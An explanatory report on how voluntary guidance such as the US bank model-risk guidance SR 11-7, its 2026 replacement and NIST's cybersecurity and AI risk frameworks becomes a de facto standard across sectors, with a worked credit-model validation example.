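# How voluntary guidance from one sector becomes a de facto AI standard in others

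## What is voluntary guidance, and why do firms follow it?

Voluntary guidance is a public body's advice on good practice, without the legal force of a rule. US banking agencies have published such advice on the quantitative models that banks rely on. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement and standards agency that regulates no industry, has published frameworks for managing the risks of cyberattacks and artificial intelligence. Some of these documents have become de facto standards, meaning benchmarks that firms must meet in practice although no law requires it. Their use has also spread to sectors and purposes they were not written for, a process usually called diffusion.

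Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, for example, requires a structured evaluation of every use of AI, whether its own staff or an outside supplier built the system. It bases the evaluation framework partly on NIST's best practices. A company that wants to sell the network a tool for summarising patient records must therefore have it evaluated partly against those practices, even though no federal law requires the company to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and NIST has no inspectors to enforce it.

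Other hospitals can pick up the same expectation from their industry bodies. The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of care providers, insurers and manufacturers, turns the AI RMF and other sources into a seven-phase procedure for vetting AI suppliers. It includes sample contract clauses and a list of questions for vendors. The Council states in a disclaimer that use of the guide is "neither required nor guarantees compliance" with the law. But a hospital that takes the advice will write parts of it into a purchase contract, and once the supplier signs, those parts bind it even though it was free to ignore NIST and the Council.

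### Statutes, rules, guidance, frameworks and standards

Only some of the documents a supplier encounters are law. Legislatures pass statutes, and agencies use the powers those statutes give them to make rules, or regulations, which are also binding law. A US agency must normally publish a draft rule and consider public comments before adopting it, but it can issue guidance without doing either. Agencies use guidance to tell the public how they intend to interpret the law or exercise discretion. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) cites estimates that guidance runs to 20 to 200 times as many pages as the regulations themselves.

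A framework is an organised set of practices for managing a risk. Users adapt it to their own circumstances, and it usually has no pass mark. A technical standard is narrower and sets specific requirements, often detailed enough to test. Both kinds of demand appear in University of Missouri Health Care's *Request for Proposal 31201* (2025), a tender for an AI tool that searches patient charts for missing documentation. Bidders must show that their product connects to the hospital's records through standard interfaces such as FHIR and HL7, the health industry's formats for exchanging data. They must also "ensure transparency of algorithms used for documentation recommendations". An engineer can test the connection, but whether an algorithm is transparent depends on how the bidder and the hospital interpret the word.

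Lawyers call guidance, frameworks and technical standards "soft law". Gary Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. Marchant, who advocates soft law, calls it a second-best solution, and Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Private Standards-Based Approach to AI Governance*, use the same phrase for the voluntary consensus standards they recommend for AI.

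Claims about the influence of soft law often conflate citation, adoption and changed conduct, which each need separate evidence. An organisation may cite a document, as the Council cites the AI RMF. It may adopt the document, as Hackensack Meridian Health does in part when it builds a review procedure from NIST's practices. Or it may change its conduct, for instance by turning down a product it would otherwise have bought. Citations are easy to count but prove little about influence. Adoption is harder to see from outside, since a board can approve a policy that the company's engineers never open. Evidence of changed conduct is the scarcest, because it requires some idea of what the firm would have done without the document.

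### Four sources of pressure

Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, has gathered unusually direct evidence of how guidance works in practice. Between September 2016 and July 2017 he interviewed 135 people across eight areas of federal regulation, including drugs, the environment, workplace safety and banking. About half worked in industry and a quarter in the agencies, and most of the rest came from advocacy groups and unions. He found them by referral, starting with well-connected people at the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, and kept the interviews open-ended. This method is good for learning how pressure to follow guidance works, but not for measuring how common it is. Coverage was also uneven, since experts on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made up nearly half the sample and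 at most fifteen people were banking experts.

He traced the pressure to four sources: the need for an agency's advance approval, continuous monitoring, the firm's own compliance staff, and the threat of enforcement after the fact.

Some of the clearest cases of firms following voluntary guidance arise when they need an agency's approval before selling a product. A drug maker cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and it may commit tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to trials before it learns the FDA's decision. Because the FDA uses guidance to describe the trials it finds acceptable, companies follow that guidance closely. One former senior official advised applicants to find out what the agency wants and then "do it and don't argue". In Parrillo's analysis, the incentive to follow guidance grows with the value of the approval, the uncertainty of getting it, the cost of applying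 again and the agency's freedom to delay. With pesticides, the EPA loses this leverage once it registers a product. Before registration, the manufacturer runs the studies that the agency's guidance recommends. Most registrations then stay in place permanently, and an EPA official conceded that a manufacturer who holds one can answer further requests with "thanks, we're not interested".

Banks follow guidance largely because regulators supervise them continually. Examiners from one agency or another visit a typical bank about once a year and stay year-round at the largest. The law is so complicated that examiners will always find some violation, so a bank wants them to treat it as an honest mistake. A former senior Federal Reserve official who had counselled banks thought it unwise ever to tell an examiner that a document "was only guidance". But one interviewee with experience in consumer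 finance guessed that a bank might antagonise its regulator over a business line worth $100 million, though not over one worth $10 million or $20 million.

Fear of a regulator's displeasure can lead companies to follow guidance even when the fear is not well founded. Companies defer to the FDA, although several interviewees who knew the agency told Parrillo that companies greatly exaggerate the risk of retaliation and that its reviewers decide applications on the data.

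The employees who read guidance are often the least inclined to resist it. Parrillo describes how compliance departments grew rapidly after 1991, when new federal sentencing guidelines encouraged companies to build them and prosecutors began to make them a condition of settlements. Many compliance officers are not lawyers. The same former Federal Reserve official says they "don't care" whether a policy comes from a rule or from guidance, because they want to know what they have to do. Smaller firms hire outside specialists who take the same attitude. Doctors' practices, for example, commonly hand their billing to companies that learn the federal Medicare programme's guidance in detail and follow it.

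The threat of enforcement after the fact varies most from one field to another. A firm that thinks of departing from guidance weighs the chance that the agency will notice, the cost of the proceedings whatever their outcome, the chance of losing, and the penalty. In health care, the inspector general of the federal health department excludes some three or four thousand people and firms a year from programmes such as Medicare, and exclusion can close a hospital, so providers settle and seldom test in court whether the guidance was right. Bad publicity can also hurt a firm, but how much depends on who the alleged victims are. Studies of share prices that Parrillo reviews found that when the victims are a company's own customers or investors, its shares often lose much more than the expected penalties, damages and settlements. When the victims are strangers, as with most pollution, the loss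 is about the size of those payments, so the publicity itself seems to add nothing to it.

Workplace safety offers only a partial check on the theory, because the same interviews produced both the theory and the cases that fit it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) approves nothing in advance. It has so few inspectors that an average employer can expect a visit roughly once a century, and advocates whom Parrillo interviewed put its usual fines at $3,000 to $5,000. Full-time safety staff are rare in companies with fewer than 500 to 1,000 employees. A safety consultant who had spent 29 years at OSHA said that the average construction company or manufacturer follows its guidance "not at all". By contrast, a separate agency inspects each mine four times a year, and a former analyst at both agencies recalled that mine operators received guidance constantly as a normal part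 of business. One case fits the theory less well. A former deputy head of OSHA reported that its guidance had a "pretty uniform and profound" influence on the Fortune 100 companies he advised. Those companies have safety departments, which suggests that professional staff can sustain considerable compliance even where the agency has little leverage.

Earlier critics of guidance, such as Robert Anthony in an influential 1992 article, argued that agencies often set out to coerce firms through guidance while pretending that it did not bind. Parrillo agrees about the coercion but disputes the motive. Congress, not the officials who draft guidance, decided that drugs need approval and banks need examiners, and those requirements put pressure on firms whatever the officials intend. In his own summary, Parrillo calls the problem institutional rather than one of "bureaucratic bad faith". He adds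 that if knowing about the pressure counted as an intent to coerce, most agencies would have to stop issuing guidance.

His conclusion has an implication he does not pursue. If guidance gets its force from the system around it, another industry will not gain that force just by copying the text.

### What is left outside the sector

When guidance spreads to other sectors, the regulator's powers to approve and monitor do not spread with it. A Federal Reserve examiner has no authority over a company that sells software only to hospitals, and that company needs no bank regulator's consent to launch a product. NIST does not license or examine firms in any sector, so any pressure to follow its AI RMF must come from others.

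Compliance staff and consultants may carry practices from one sector to another. A risk manager who leaves a bank for an insurer or a technology company takes along habits, templates and a sense of what a competent programme looks like, and a consultant can sell the same method to clients in several industries. Parrillo documents the work of such people within a sector, so their role between sectors is an extrapolation, though sociology gives good reason to expect it. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, gives three reasons why organisations in the same field become so alike. Firms come under pressure from the state and from organisations they depend on, such as large customers. Managers who are unsure what works copy a peer that seems successful. Professional norms also spread through shared training, associations and hiring. The paper stresses that a practice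 can spread in these ways without being more efficient. A framework can therefore become common among firms that have no evidence that it reduces their risk.

Imitation and professional habit may explain why a firm adopts a framework, but they are weaker reasons to keep following it when it becomes expensive. An outside party then has to penalize firms for abandoning it. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who studied soft law together at Arizona State University, look to indirect enforcement, in which bodies other than a regulator attach consequences to a voluntary document. Among Marchant's many examples, business partners could demand certification before signing a contract, insurers could make risk management a condition of cover, and funders and journals could refuse work that ignores a code of conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business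 practices, could act against a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then does not. In an injury lawsuit, a court could treat departure from a well-known private standard as evidence that the company fell short of the standard of care, the caution the law expects of a reasonable firm in its position.

In 2019 most of this was still only a possibility. Marchant's main precedent was insurance for nanotechnology, where some insurers had imposed such conditions. The database that he and Gutierrez then built suggests how little had happened by that date. It covers 634 soft-law programmes for AI up to December 2019, about 90% of them no more than four years old. In the Carnegie Council's podcast *Approches non contraignantes de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2021), Marchant said that only about a third contained any mechanism for implementation or enforcement. Gutierrez added that successful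 programmes in earlier technologies had relied on one of three incentives: firms expected binding law to follow, hoped to prevent it, or gained some benefit of their own from complying, such as protection in litigation. According to the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, programmes were more effective when they had credible indirect enforcement and were perceived as legitimate. The database records only what programmes contain on paper, so it cannot show whether firms complied.

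A large buyer is the closest substitute for a regulator with the power of approval. University of Missouri Health Care warns bidders that a "No" to any mandatory item may eliminate them. Its contract runs for three years with two optional one-year extensions, which gives the hospital a chance to reconsider. But a software company that loses in Missouri can bid elsewhere, while a drug maker has no alternative to the FDA. The pressure depends on how many buyers ask for the same thing, so shared questionnaires increase it. Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* describes one such questionnaire, a standard set of disclosures for hospitals to request from AI suppliers. A buyer can also make exceptions more easily than an agency. Parrillo found that agencies often refuse exceptions because the firm's competitors would protest or demand the same treatment.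 The Missouri hospital invites bidders to explain a "No", for instance by saying that the feature is coming.

Enforcement after the fact tends to follow common practice. David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, told Parrillo that the agency could rarely use guidance to raise standards among reputable firms, because it tended to win cases only against companies that fell below a norm their industry already accepted. If courts and agencies elsewhere behave the same way, a framework has to spread through purchasing, habit and imitation before a firm that ignores it looks careless. The FTC's power over broken promises also gives cautious firms a reason not to make promises, since it reaches only companies that have made them.

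### A test for a de facto standard

Whether a voluntary document has become a de facto standard for a group of firms depends on who asks them to follow it, what they lose by refusing, and whether anyone can check that they comply. The request has to come from someone who controls something the firm wants, such as a contract, an insurance policy or a favourable judgment; praise from a trade association is not enough. The loss from refusing has to be large relative to the burden of complying. Someone outside the firm also has to be able to check whether it does what it claims; otherwise, the easiest response is just to write a good policy. A document can meet all three conditions without making anyone safer, because they concern only the pressure on firms to comply.

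Drug companies have strong reason to follow FDA guidance on trials, since the agency asks them to, refusing can waste an investment of $100 million, and reviewers see the data. A small builder has little reason to follow OSHA guidance because it will probably never meet an inspector, though an oil refinery may have strong reason to. The reasons to follow a single document can also be stronger in one sector than in another.

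Some hospitals ask AI suppliers about the AI RMF or practices derived from it, and a supplier may lose a sale if its answer is unsatisfactory. But these answers are hard to check. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, opens its article *10 questions to ask health tech AI vendors before signing* with a question about certification by HITRUST, a private body whose most demanding certificate requires a validated assessment and lasts two years. A hospital can check whether a supplier holds that certificate. NIST issues no certificate for the AI RMF, so a supplier can answer a question about it by describing its own practices, and the hospital must either believe the description or pay someone to investigate.

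## How did bank guidance on model risk spread beyond banks?

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the quantitative models that banks use to lend, trade and measure risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that carried it. Unlike NIST's AI RMF, it was backed by examiners who could ask a bank for evidence of its work. It also became a reference for people who aren't subject to bank examination, including those who write AI governance manuals. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a looser text that excludes generative AI, and several documents that rely on SR 11-7 do not yet reflect the change.

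### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as any method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to data to produce a quantitative estimate. The inputs can be opinions, as long as the output is a number. The definition therefore covers a formula that predicts loan defaults and a scorecard built from loan officers' judgments, but not a lawyer's memo. Little in it is specific to banking, and it would also cover a hospital's score for a patient's risk of sepsis. This breadth may help to explain why people in other fields found the text easy to borrow.

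The agencies used "model risk" to mean the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. Misusing an accurate model can do as much damage as using a wrong one. For example, a bank might apply a model of mortgage defaults to credit cards, where borrowers behave differently.

The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who can get a model changed. Reviewers need an incentive to find faults, which is stronger when they did not build the model and their pay does not depend on approving it. They also need enough technical skill to follow the model, and enough influence that the head of lending cannot ignore a correct criticism. The agencies suggested judging influence by whether the bank had changed its models, or how it used them, after reviewers objected.

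Banks were also supposed to keep an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry would list the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible and the dates of past and planned validation. With a complete inventory, a bank can notice, for example, that several of its models depend on the same forecast of house prices and could fail together.

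The same principles applied to models that banks buy. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to require evidence from vendors about a product's design, testing and limitations, and then to check the product against the bank's own results. The guidance therefore also affected software companies that no bank regulator supervises. A company that has written such documentation for a bank could easily offer it to a hospital. This is a plausible way for the guidance to have spread, but it is not documented.

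SR 11-7 was formally advice, but its wording was firm. The agencies wanted each model reviewed at least once a year and told all banks to align their internal policies with "supervisory expectations". The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), applied the guidance to every banking organisation the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to its size, complexity and use of models.

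### A credit model taken through validation

Validation means checking that a model performs as intended. The agencies divided it into an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

A bank offers one-year personal loans of $10,000 and wants to estimate each applicant's chance of default. Its analysts study 40,000 past loans and fit a logistic regression, a standard formula that converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The inputs are D, the share of the applicant's income that goes on debt payments, and M, the number of payments the applicant has missed in the past two years:

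z = −4 + 3D + 0.8M

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For an applicant who spends 40% of her income on debt and has missed one payment, z is −2 and the probability is 11.9%. The bank rejects anyone above 15%. It plans to sell the loans through a new website.

Before the launch, reviewers who did not help build the model evaluate its conceptual soundness. They read the developers' documentation, compare the formula with alternatives and published research, and test how it responds to small changes. If the applicant's debt share rises to 45%, her estimated risk rises to 13.6%, which looks reasonable. A second missed payment raises it to 23.1%, so the reviewers ask whether the data include enough such borrowers to support that large a jump. They also check whether the past borrowers resemble the future ones. Only 5% of past borrowers were self-employed, but the bank expects 30% of website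 customers to be, and the formula does not include employment. Under SR 11-7, a bank that found a significant deficiency was supposed to keep the model out of use or restrict it tightly until the bank fixed the problem. The reviewers approve the launch on condition that the bank tracks self-employed borrowers separately and stops lending to them if too many fall behind early. The bank records the restriction in its model inventory.

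Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes into use. In the second month, loan officers overrule 12% of the model's rejections, up from 3% in the first. The agencies regarded a high override rate as a likely sign that a model needs revision, so the monitoring team investigates. It finds that a change to the website now makes applicants enter their income after tax, whereas the developers had used income before tax. An applicant who earns $5,000 a month before tax and pays $2,000 towards debt has a debt share of 40%. The website records her after-tax income of $4,000, which makes the share 50% and raises her estimated risk from 11.9% to 15.4%, so the bank turns her down. The team corrects the form and recalculates the scores. It also compares the model's estimates with a benchmark, in this case a credit bureau's estimates. The estimates are similar for salaried borrowers, but for the self-employed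 the bureau predicts that about 8% will default and the bank's model predicts 4.9%. The bureau could be wrong, so the gap is only a reason to look further.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what borrowers did. A full test takes a year, so the bank first watches for missed payments in the first three months as an early sign. It finds that 6% of self-employed borrowers miss one, against 2% of salaried borrowers, and stops lending to the self-employed. By then it has made 10,000 loans. The model's average estimated default rate for these loans is 4%, which implies 400 defaults, but a year later the bank counts 520. If defaults were independent of one another, the total would fall between about 362 and 438 in 95 cases out of 100. But many borrowers get into trouble at once when the economy weakens, so the true range is wider, and the total alone doesn't show that the model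 is wrong.

The model mainly underestimated defaults among self-employed borrowers. It predicted 148 defaults among the 3,000 self-employed borrowers, and 261 occurred. Among the 7,000 salaried borrowers, it predicted 252, and 259 occurred. If the bank loses 60% of each defaulted loan, the 120 unexpected defaults cost it $720,000.

The bank could adjust the formula by adding 0.6 to z for self-employed applicants. That would raise their average estimate to roughly 8.6%, close to the 8.7% who defaulted. The agencies wanted banks to test an adjusted model alongside the original against real outcomes before replacing the original. They didn't set a limit on unexpected defaults, so each bank chose its own thresholds and examiners judged whether those were sensible. An organisation outside banking that copies the method has no examiner to judge its thresholds.

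### From US banks to other regulators

The agencies' own documents record how the guidance spread within US banking. The OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011) carries a note extending the guidance to federal savings associations, which traditionally specialise in mortgages, from January 2012. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the text in June 2017 with technical changes, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In 2021 the agencies added a statement on the systems banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. At each step a regulator with its own examiners took up the text, so the pressure to follow it spread too.

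The British equivalent, *Model risk management principles for banks*, known as SS1/23, contains five principles. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published them on 17 May 2023, and they took effect a year later. The PRA had proposed them for all UK banks, building societies and the larger investment firms. After consultation, it limited them to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold. JD Supra, a legal publisher, reported that the PRA still thought other firms might find the contents "useful". By saying so, the PRA was inviting those firms to follow principles it had just decided not to apply to them.

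The page *SR 11-7* from MathWorks, which sells modelling software, describes other countries' guidance as "similar to SR 11-7". Canada's financial regulator also has a guideline on model risk, called E-23. Similarity does not prove that one regulator copied another, because a common cause could account for much of it. International rules from the Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors, allow some banks to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, which gave supervisors in many countries the same reason to worry about models. The Federal Reserve and OCC named the Basel rules as one cause of banks' growing reliance on models, and the British principles apply only to banks that use models to calculate capital requirements.

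### Borrowing and resemblance outside finance

The clearest borrowing outside finance is in NIST's AI RMF Playbook, a collection of suggestions for putting the AI RMF into practice. NIST lists SR 11-7 among the references for one entry and cites the OCC's August 2021 handbook booklet on model risk for another.

The Playbook also borrows the term "effective challenge", but uses it differently. According to *NIST AI RMF*, a summary by the AI governance company Holistic AI, some organisations give development, risk management and auditing to separate teams, and those too small to do so can use effective challenge instead. The summary describes it as a "culture-based practice" in which experts with the authority to make changes question important decisions. In SR 11-7, effective challenge was a principle for banks of every size, and the agencies thought reviewers had a stronger incentive to criticise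 when they were more separate from developers. A company can therefore adopt the term from NIST with much less separation than a bank would have needed. It can also leave the practice out, since NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

The evidence that bank guidance influenced health systems is weak. Hackensack Meridian Health and the Health Sector Coordinating Council both drew on NIST's work, and NIST cites SR 11-7, so some of its ideas may have reached hospitals this way. But the citation is attached to one Playbook entry, and the hospitals could have used other parts of NIST's work. Medicine also has its own long tradition of testing products before relying on them.

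Resemblance is even easier to mistake for borrowing in corporate manuals. In a paper on AI governance, IBM recommends controls that match "oversight intensity to impact" and names model risk among the established disciplines that companies should build on. Banks did much to develop that discipline, so they probably had some influence on IBM's advice. But the idea of checking important systems more carefully than trivial ones is also common in engineering and auditing, so the wording does not show that IBM took it from SR 11-7.

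AI vendors cite the guidance more openly. Signzy's *Model Risk Management SR 11-7* describes it as "widely followed as a de facto standard" for model governance. This is poor evidence, because Signzy sells compliance software and gains if its customers believe the claim. KYE Protocol's *Fed SR 11-7*, a product page, reduces the guidance to five "requirements" and reports that the product enforces four of them, or "80% covered". The guidance is 21 pages long, and much of it concerns matters of judgment that software can hardly enforce, such as whether reviewers have enough standing in the organisation. FINOS's *SR 11-7*, an entry in an AI governance framework from a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists the guidance only as a reference. FINOS and Signzy both serve the financial industry, so their pages mainly show that the guidance has spread from banks to their suppliers.

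SR 11-7 was a de facto standard for US banks by the test in the previous section, because examiners asked for compliance, could penalize banks that refused, and could inspect the work. There is evidence that people outside finance cited it and adapted some of its ideas, but little evidence that anyone there lost a contract or a lawsuit by ignoring it.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with joint guidance, SR 26-2. The OCC also rescinded its handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and all three parts of validation, but it differs from SR 11-7 in scope and force.

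| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks of every size, with less expected of those that use few or simple models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets, plus smaller ones with significant exposure to model risk |
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that applies theory to data and produces an estimate | Only "complex" methods; excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
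| Model risk | Potential for "adverse consequences", including damage to a bank's reputation | Potential for "adverse financial consequences" |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" one | "Common industry practice" |
| Non-compliance | At odds with "supervisory expectations" | Brings no supervisory criticism in itself |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

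Some of these changes had begun earlier. The OCC had told community banks in 2025 that the guidance did not require them to validate models every year, and the OCC and the Federal Reserve had both stopped examining banks for risks to their reputation.

SR 26-2 also ties a bank's effort more closely to each model's materiality, which the bank judges from the model's purpose and how much business depends on its output. For a model it considers immaterial, the bank may do little more than identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The personal-loan model in the example covers $100 million of lending, or 0.2% of total assets at a bank with $50 billion. The bank might call the model immaterial, although under the guidance a model that manages financial risk generally deserves more scrutiny. If the bank had done so, it might never have compared the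 website's customers with the borrowers in the data, and would have learned of the problem only when the self-employed fell behind on their payments.

The agencies have also relaxed what they expect banks to demand from vendors. In 2011 they told banks to require developmental evidence, but in 2026 they acknowledge that a vendor may not hand over its code, data or methodology, and they describe understanding and monitoring the product as "sound practice". This weakens the one part of SR 11-7 that directly affected companies outside banking.

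The sentence on supervisory criticism matters most for the guidance's force, because Parrillo's interviewees followed guidance largely to stay on good terms with examiners. Under a footnote, the agencies can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" caused by poor model risk management. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, advises clients that departing from the guidance will not by itself bring criticism, but that insufficient risk management can if it leads to such practices. An examiner who finds an unvalidated model therefore has to show how it endangers the bank, which is harder than pointing to a missing report. Banks that spent fifteen years building model risk departments may keep most of their habits anyway, but it is too early to know.

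In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator objected to a broader set of policies than SR 26-2 and warned that they could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI.

### Generative AI after the exclusion

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies left generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, out of SR 26-2 because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI stays in scope, so the guidance still applies to a bank that uses machine learning to score loans. In the same footnote, the agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover, such as a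 generative AI chatbot.

This still leaves banks with little direction on the newest systems. American Banker, a trade newspaper, complained that it left them to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves. The agencies said they would "in the near future" issue a request for information, a formal call for comments, on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. ABA Banking Journal (2026), the American Bankers Association's magazine, carried a statement welcoming the plan. The agencies had apparently not issued the request by early December 2026.

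Examiners did not wait for it and by June had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued the same month that examiners already had usable tools. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) describes state attorneys general as asking Congress to go the opposite way from the federal agencies, which had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance.

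The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. In it, the OCC (2026) suggests judging a system by the consequences of failure, its authority to act and the degree of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents, and SR 26-2 would cover neither.

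Banks need not use the framework to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and the OCC says the framework creates no new expectations. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, repeats that disclaimer but adds that the document gives insight into what examiners may consider. Banks' compliance staff will probably read it with that in mind. The alert also notes that some principles of model risk management, the subject of the 2011 guidance, "may be instructive" for these systems, with adjustments for how quickly they change and how unpredictable their outputs are.

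### Documents that still rest on the 2011 text

The agencies withdrew their guidance, but they do not control other documents that cite it. NIST's Playbook still refers readers to SR 11-7 and the OCC booklet, and NIST plans to update the Playbook only after revising the AI RMF.

Some companies seem to have missed or misunderstood the change. On 10 May 2026, more than three weeks after SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, *Model Risk Management for AI Agents* (Venkataraman, 2026) told lenders that "Federal banking regulators treat AI agents as models" and cited SR 11-7. The *SR 26-2 / SR 11-7 AI Model Risk Gap Assessment Template* (2026), a worksheet from the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts, presents SR 26-2 as an extension of SR 11-7 for AI. But SR 26-2 supersedes SR 11-7 and leaves out the kinds of AI that probably worry many buyers of such a template most.

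The effect of the withdrawal outside banking depends on why an organisation cited SR 11-7. A hospital that uses independent reviewers because it thinks developers overlook their own mistakes can keep them, since the agencies did not reject that idea when they withdrew the guidance. But if the hospital told its suppliers that bank regulators expected independent review, that argument is now out of date. A contract that names SR 11-7 might still bind the parties to the guidance's terms, depending on its wording.

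The definition of a model in SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, required a quantitative output, such as a default probability. A paragraph of advice does not meet that definition, so anyone who used SR 11-7 to govern a chatbot was extending it by analogy. The agencies still wanted banks to keep rigorous controls over methods that fell outside the definition.

Replacing the old citation with the new one would create a different problem for many users outside finance. The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", but a hospital's main concern is harm to patients, so the withdrawn text would suit it better.

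## How did NIST's frameworks become a common reference for AI?

NIST has no examiners, so its frameworks could not spread the way SR 11-7 did among banks. It is part of the Department of Commerce and began in 1901 as a national bureau of weights and measures. Its web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), describes the agency's work as research, testing, guidelines, standards and best practices. NIST gave the page that title in September 2026 to match the government's new term.

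NIST's voluntary guidance became a common reference, first in cybersecurity and then in AI. Its frameworks for both fields are general enough for almost any organisation to adopt, and industry groups have adapted them to their own sectors. But because the frameworks are so general, it is hard to tell what a company that claims to follow them actually does.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to lead the development of a framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water supplies and banks, whose failure would endanger the country. NIST held workshops with industry and published the Cybersecurity Framework a year later. The framework sorted security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under each function NIST listed outcomes, such as having an inventory of devices, and pointed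 to existing standards that explain how to achieve them. A company that already followed one of those standards could describe its work in NIST's terms without redoing it.

Little in the five functions is specific to power stations, and other organisations soon adopted them. In May 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the framework to manage their own cyber risks, though it stayed voluntary for private firms. Italy and Uruguay based national frameworks on it. When NIST published version 2.0 in February 2024, it dropped critical infrastructure from the title, addressed the text to organisations of every kind and added a sixth function, govern.

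The evidence of adoption is weaker than this history suggests. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organisations used the framework in 2015 and predicted that 50% would by 2020, but "use" could mean anything from a full security programme to a chart in a board presentation. NIST reported in 2023 that people in more than 185 countries had downloaded the framework over two million times, but many of them may only have read it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the responsible agencies had measured adoption in only three of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. Eight years after publication, the government did not know how many of the intended users had adopted the framework or whether it had made them safer.

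Finance is one of the better-documented cases of adoption. The Cyber Risk Institute (CRI), a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, maintains its own version of NIST's cybersecurity framework, called the CRI Profile. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat-Informed Defense for the Financial Sector* describes the profile as a "distillation" of the framework for the sector's regulatory environment. CRI later adapted the AI RMF similarly.

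### What the AI RMF contains

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to write a voluntary framework, which became the AI RMF. NIST took comments on a concept paper and two drafts, held three workshops and published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes the framework as "non-sector-specific" and "use-case agnostic". NIST therefore wanted the AI RMF to spread across sectors from the start, unlike the Cybersecurity Framework. But NIST offered it as a resource for organisations, and a buyer or a court that uses it to decide whether a company has been careful enough is using it for a different purpose.

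In the first part, NIST explains how to think about AI risks and lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system. Such a system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful biases managed. NIST acknowledges that these characteristics can conflict. For example, a hospital may have to choose between an accurate model that nobody can explain and a simpler one that makes more mistakes.

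The second part sets out four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories:

- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's culture. It applies to all of the organisation's work on AI risk, while the other three can apply to a single system.
- **Map** means working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- **Measure** means testing the system and tracking the risks found.
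- **Manage** means deciding which risks to deal with first, what to do about them and whether to use the system at all.

NIST sets no thresholds and requires no particular tests. Under the AI RMF's measure function, an organisation should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which it was developed. NIST does not specify how many cases to test, who should judge the results or what error rate is too high. It also declines to prescribe risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation is willing to accept. This is reasonable because the same document covers both film recommendations and drug doses, and an error rate that hardly matters in the first could kill someone in the second. NIST does not certify companies that follow the framework.

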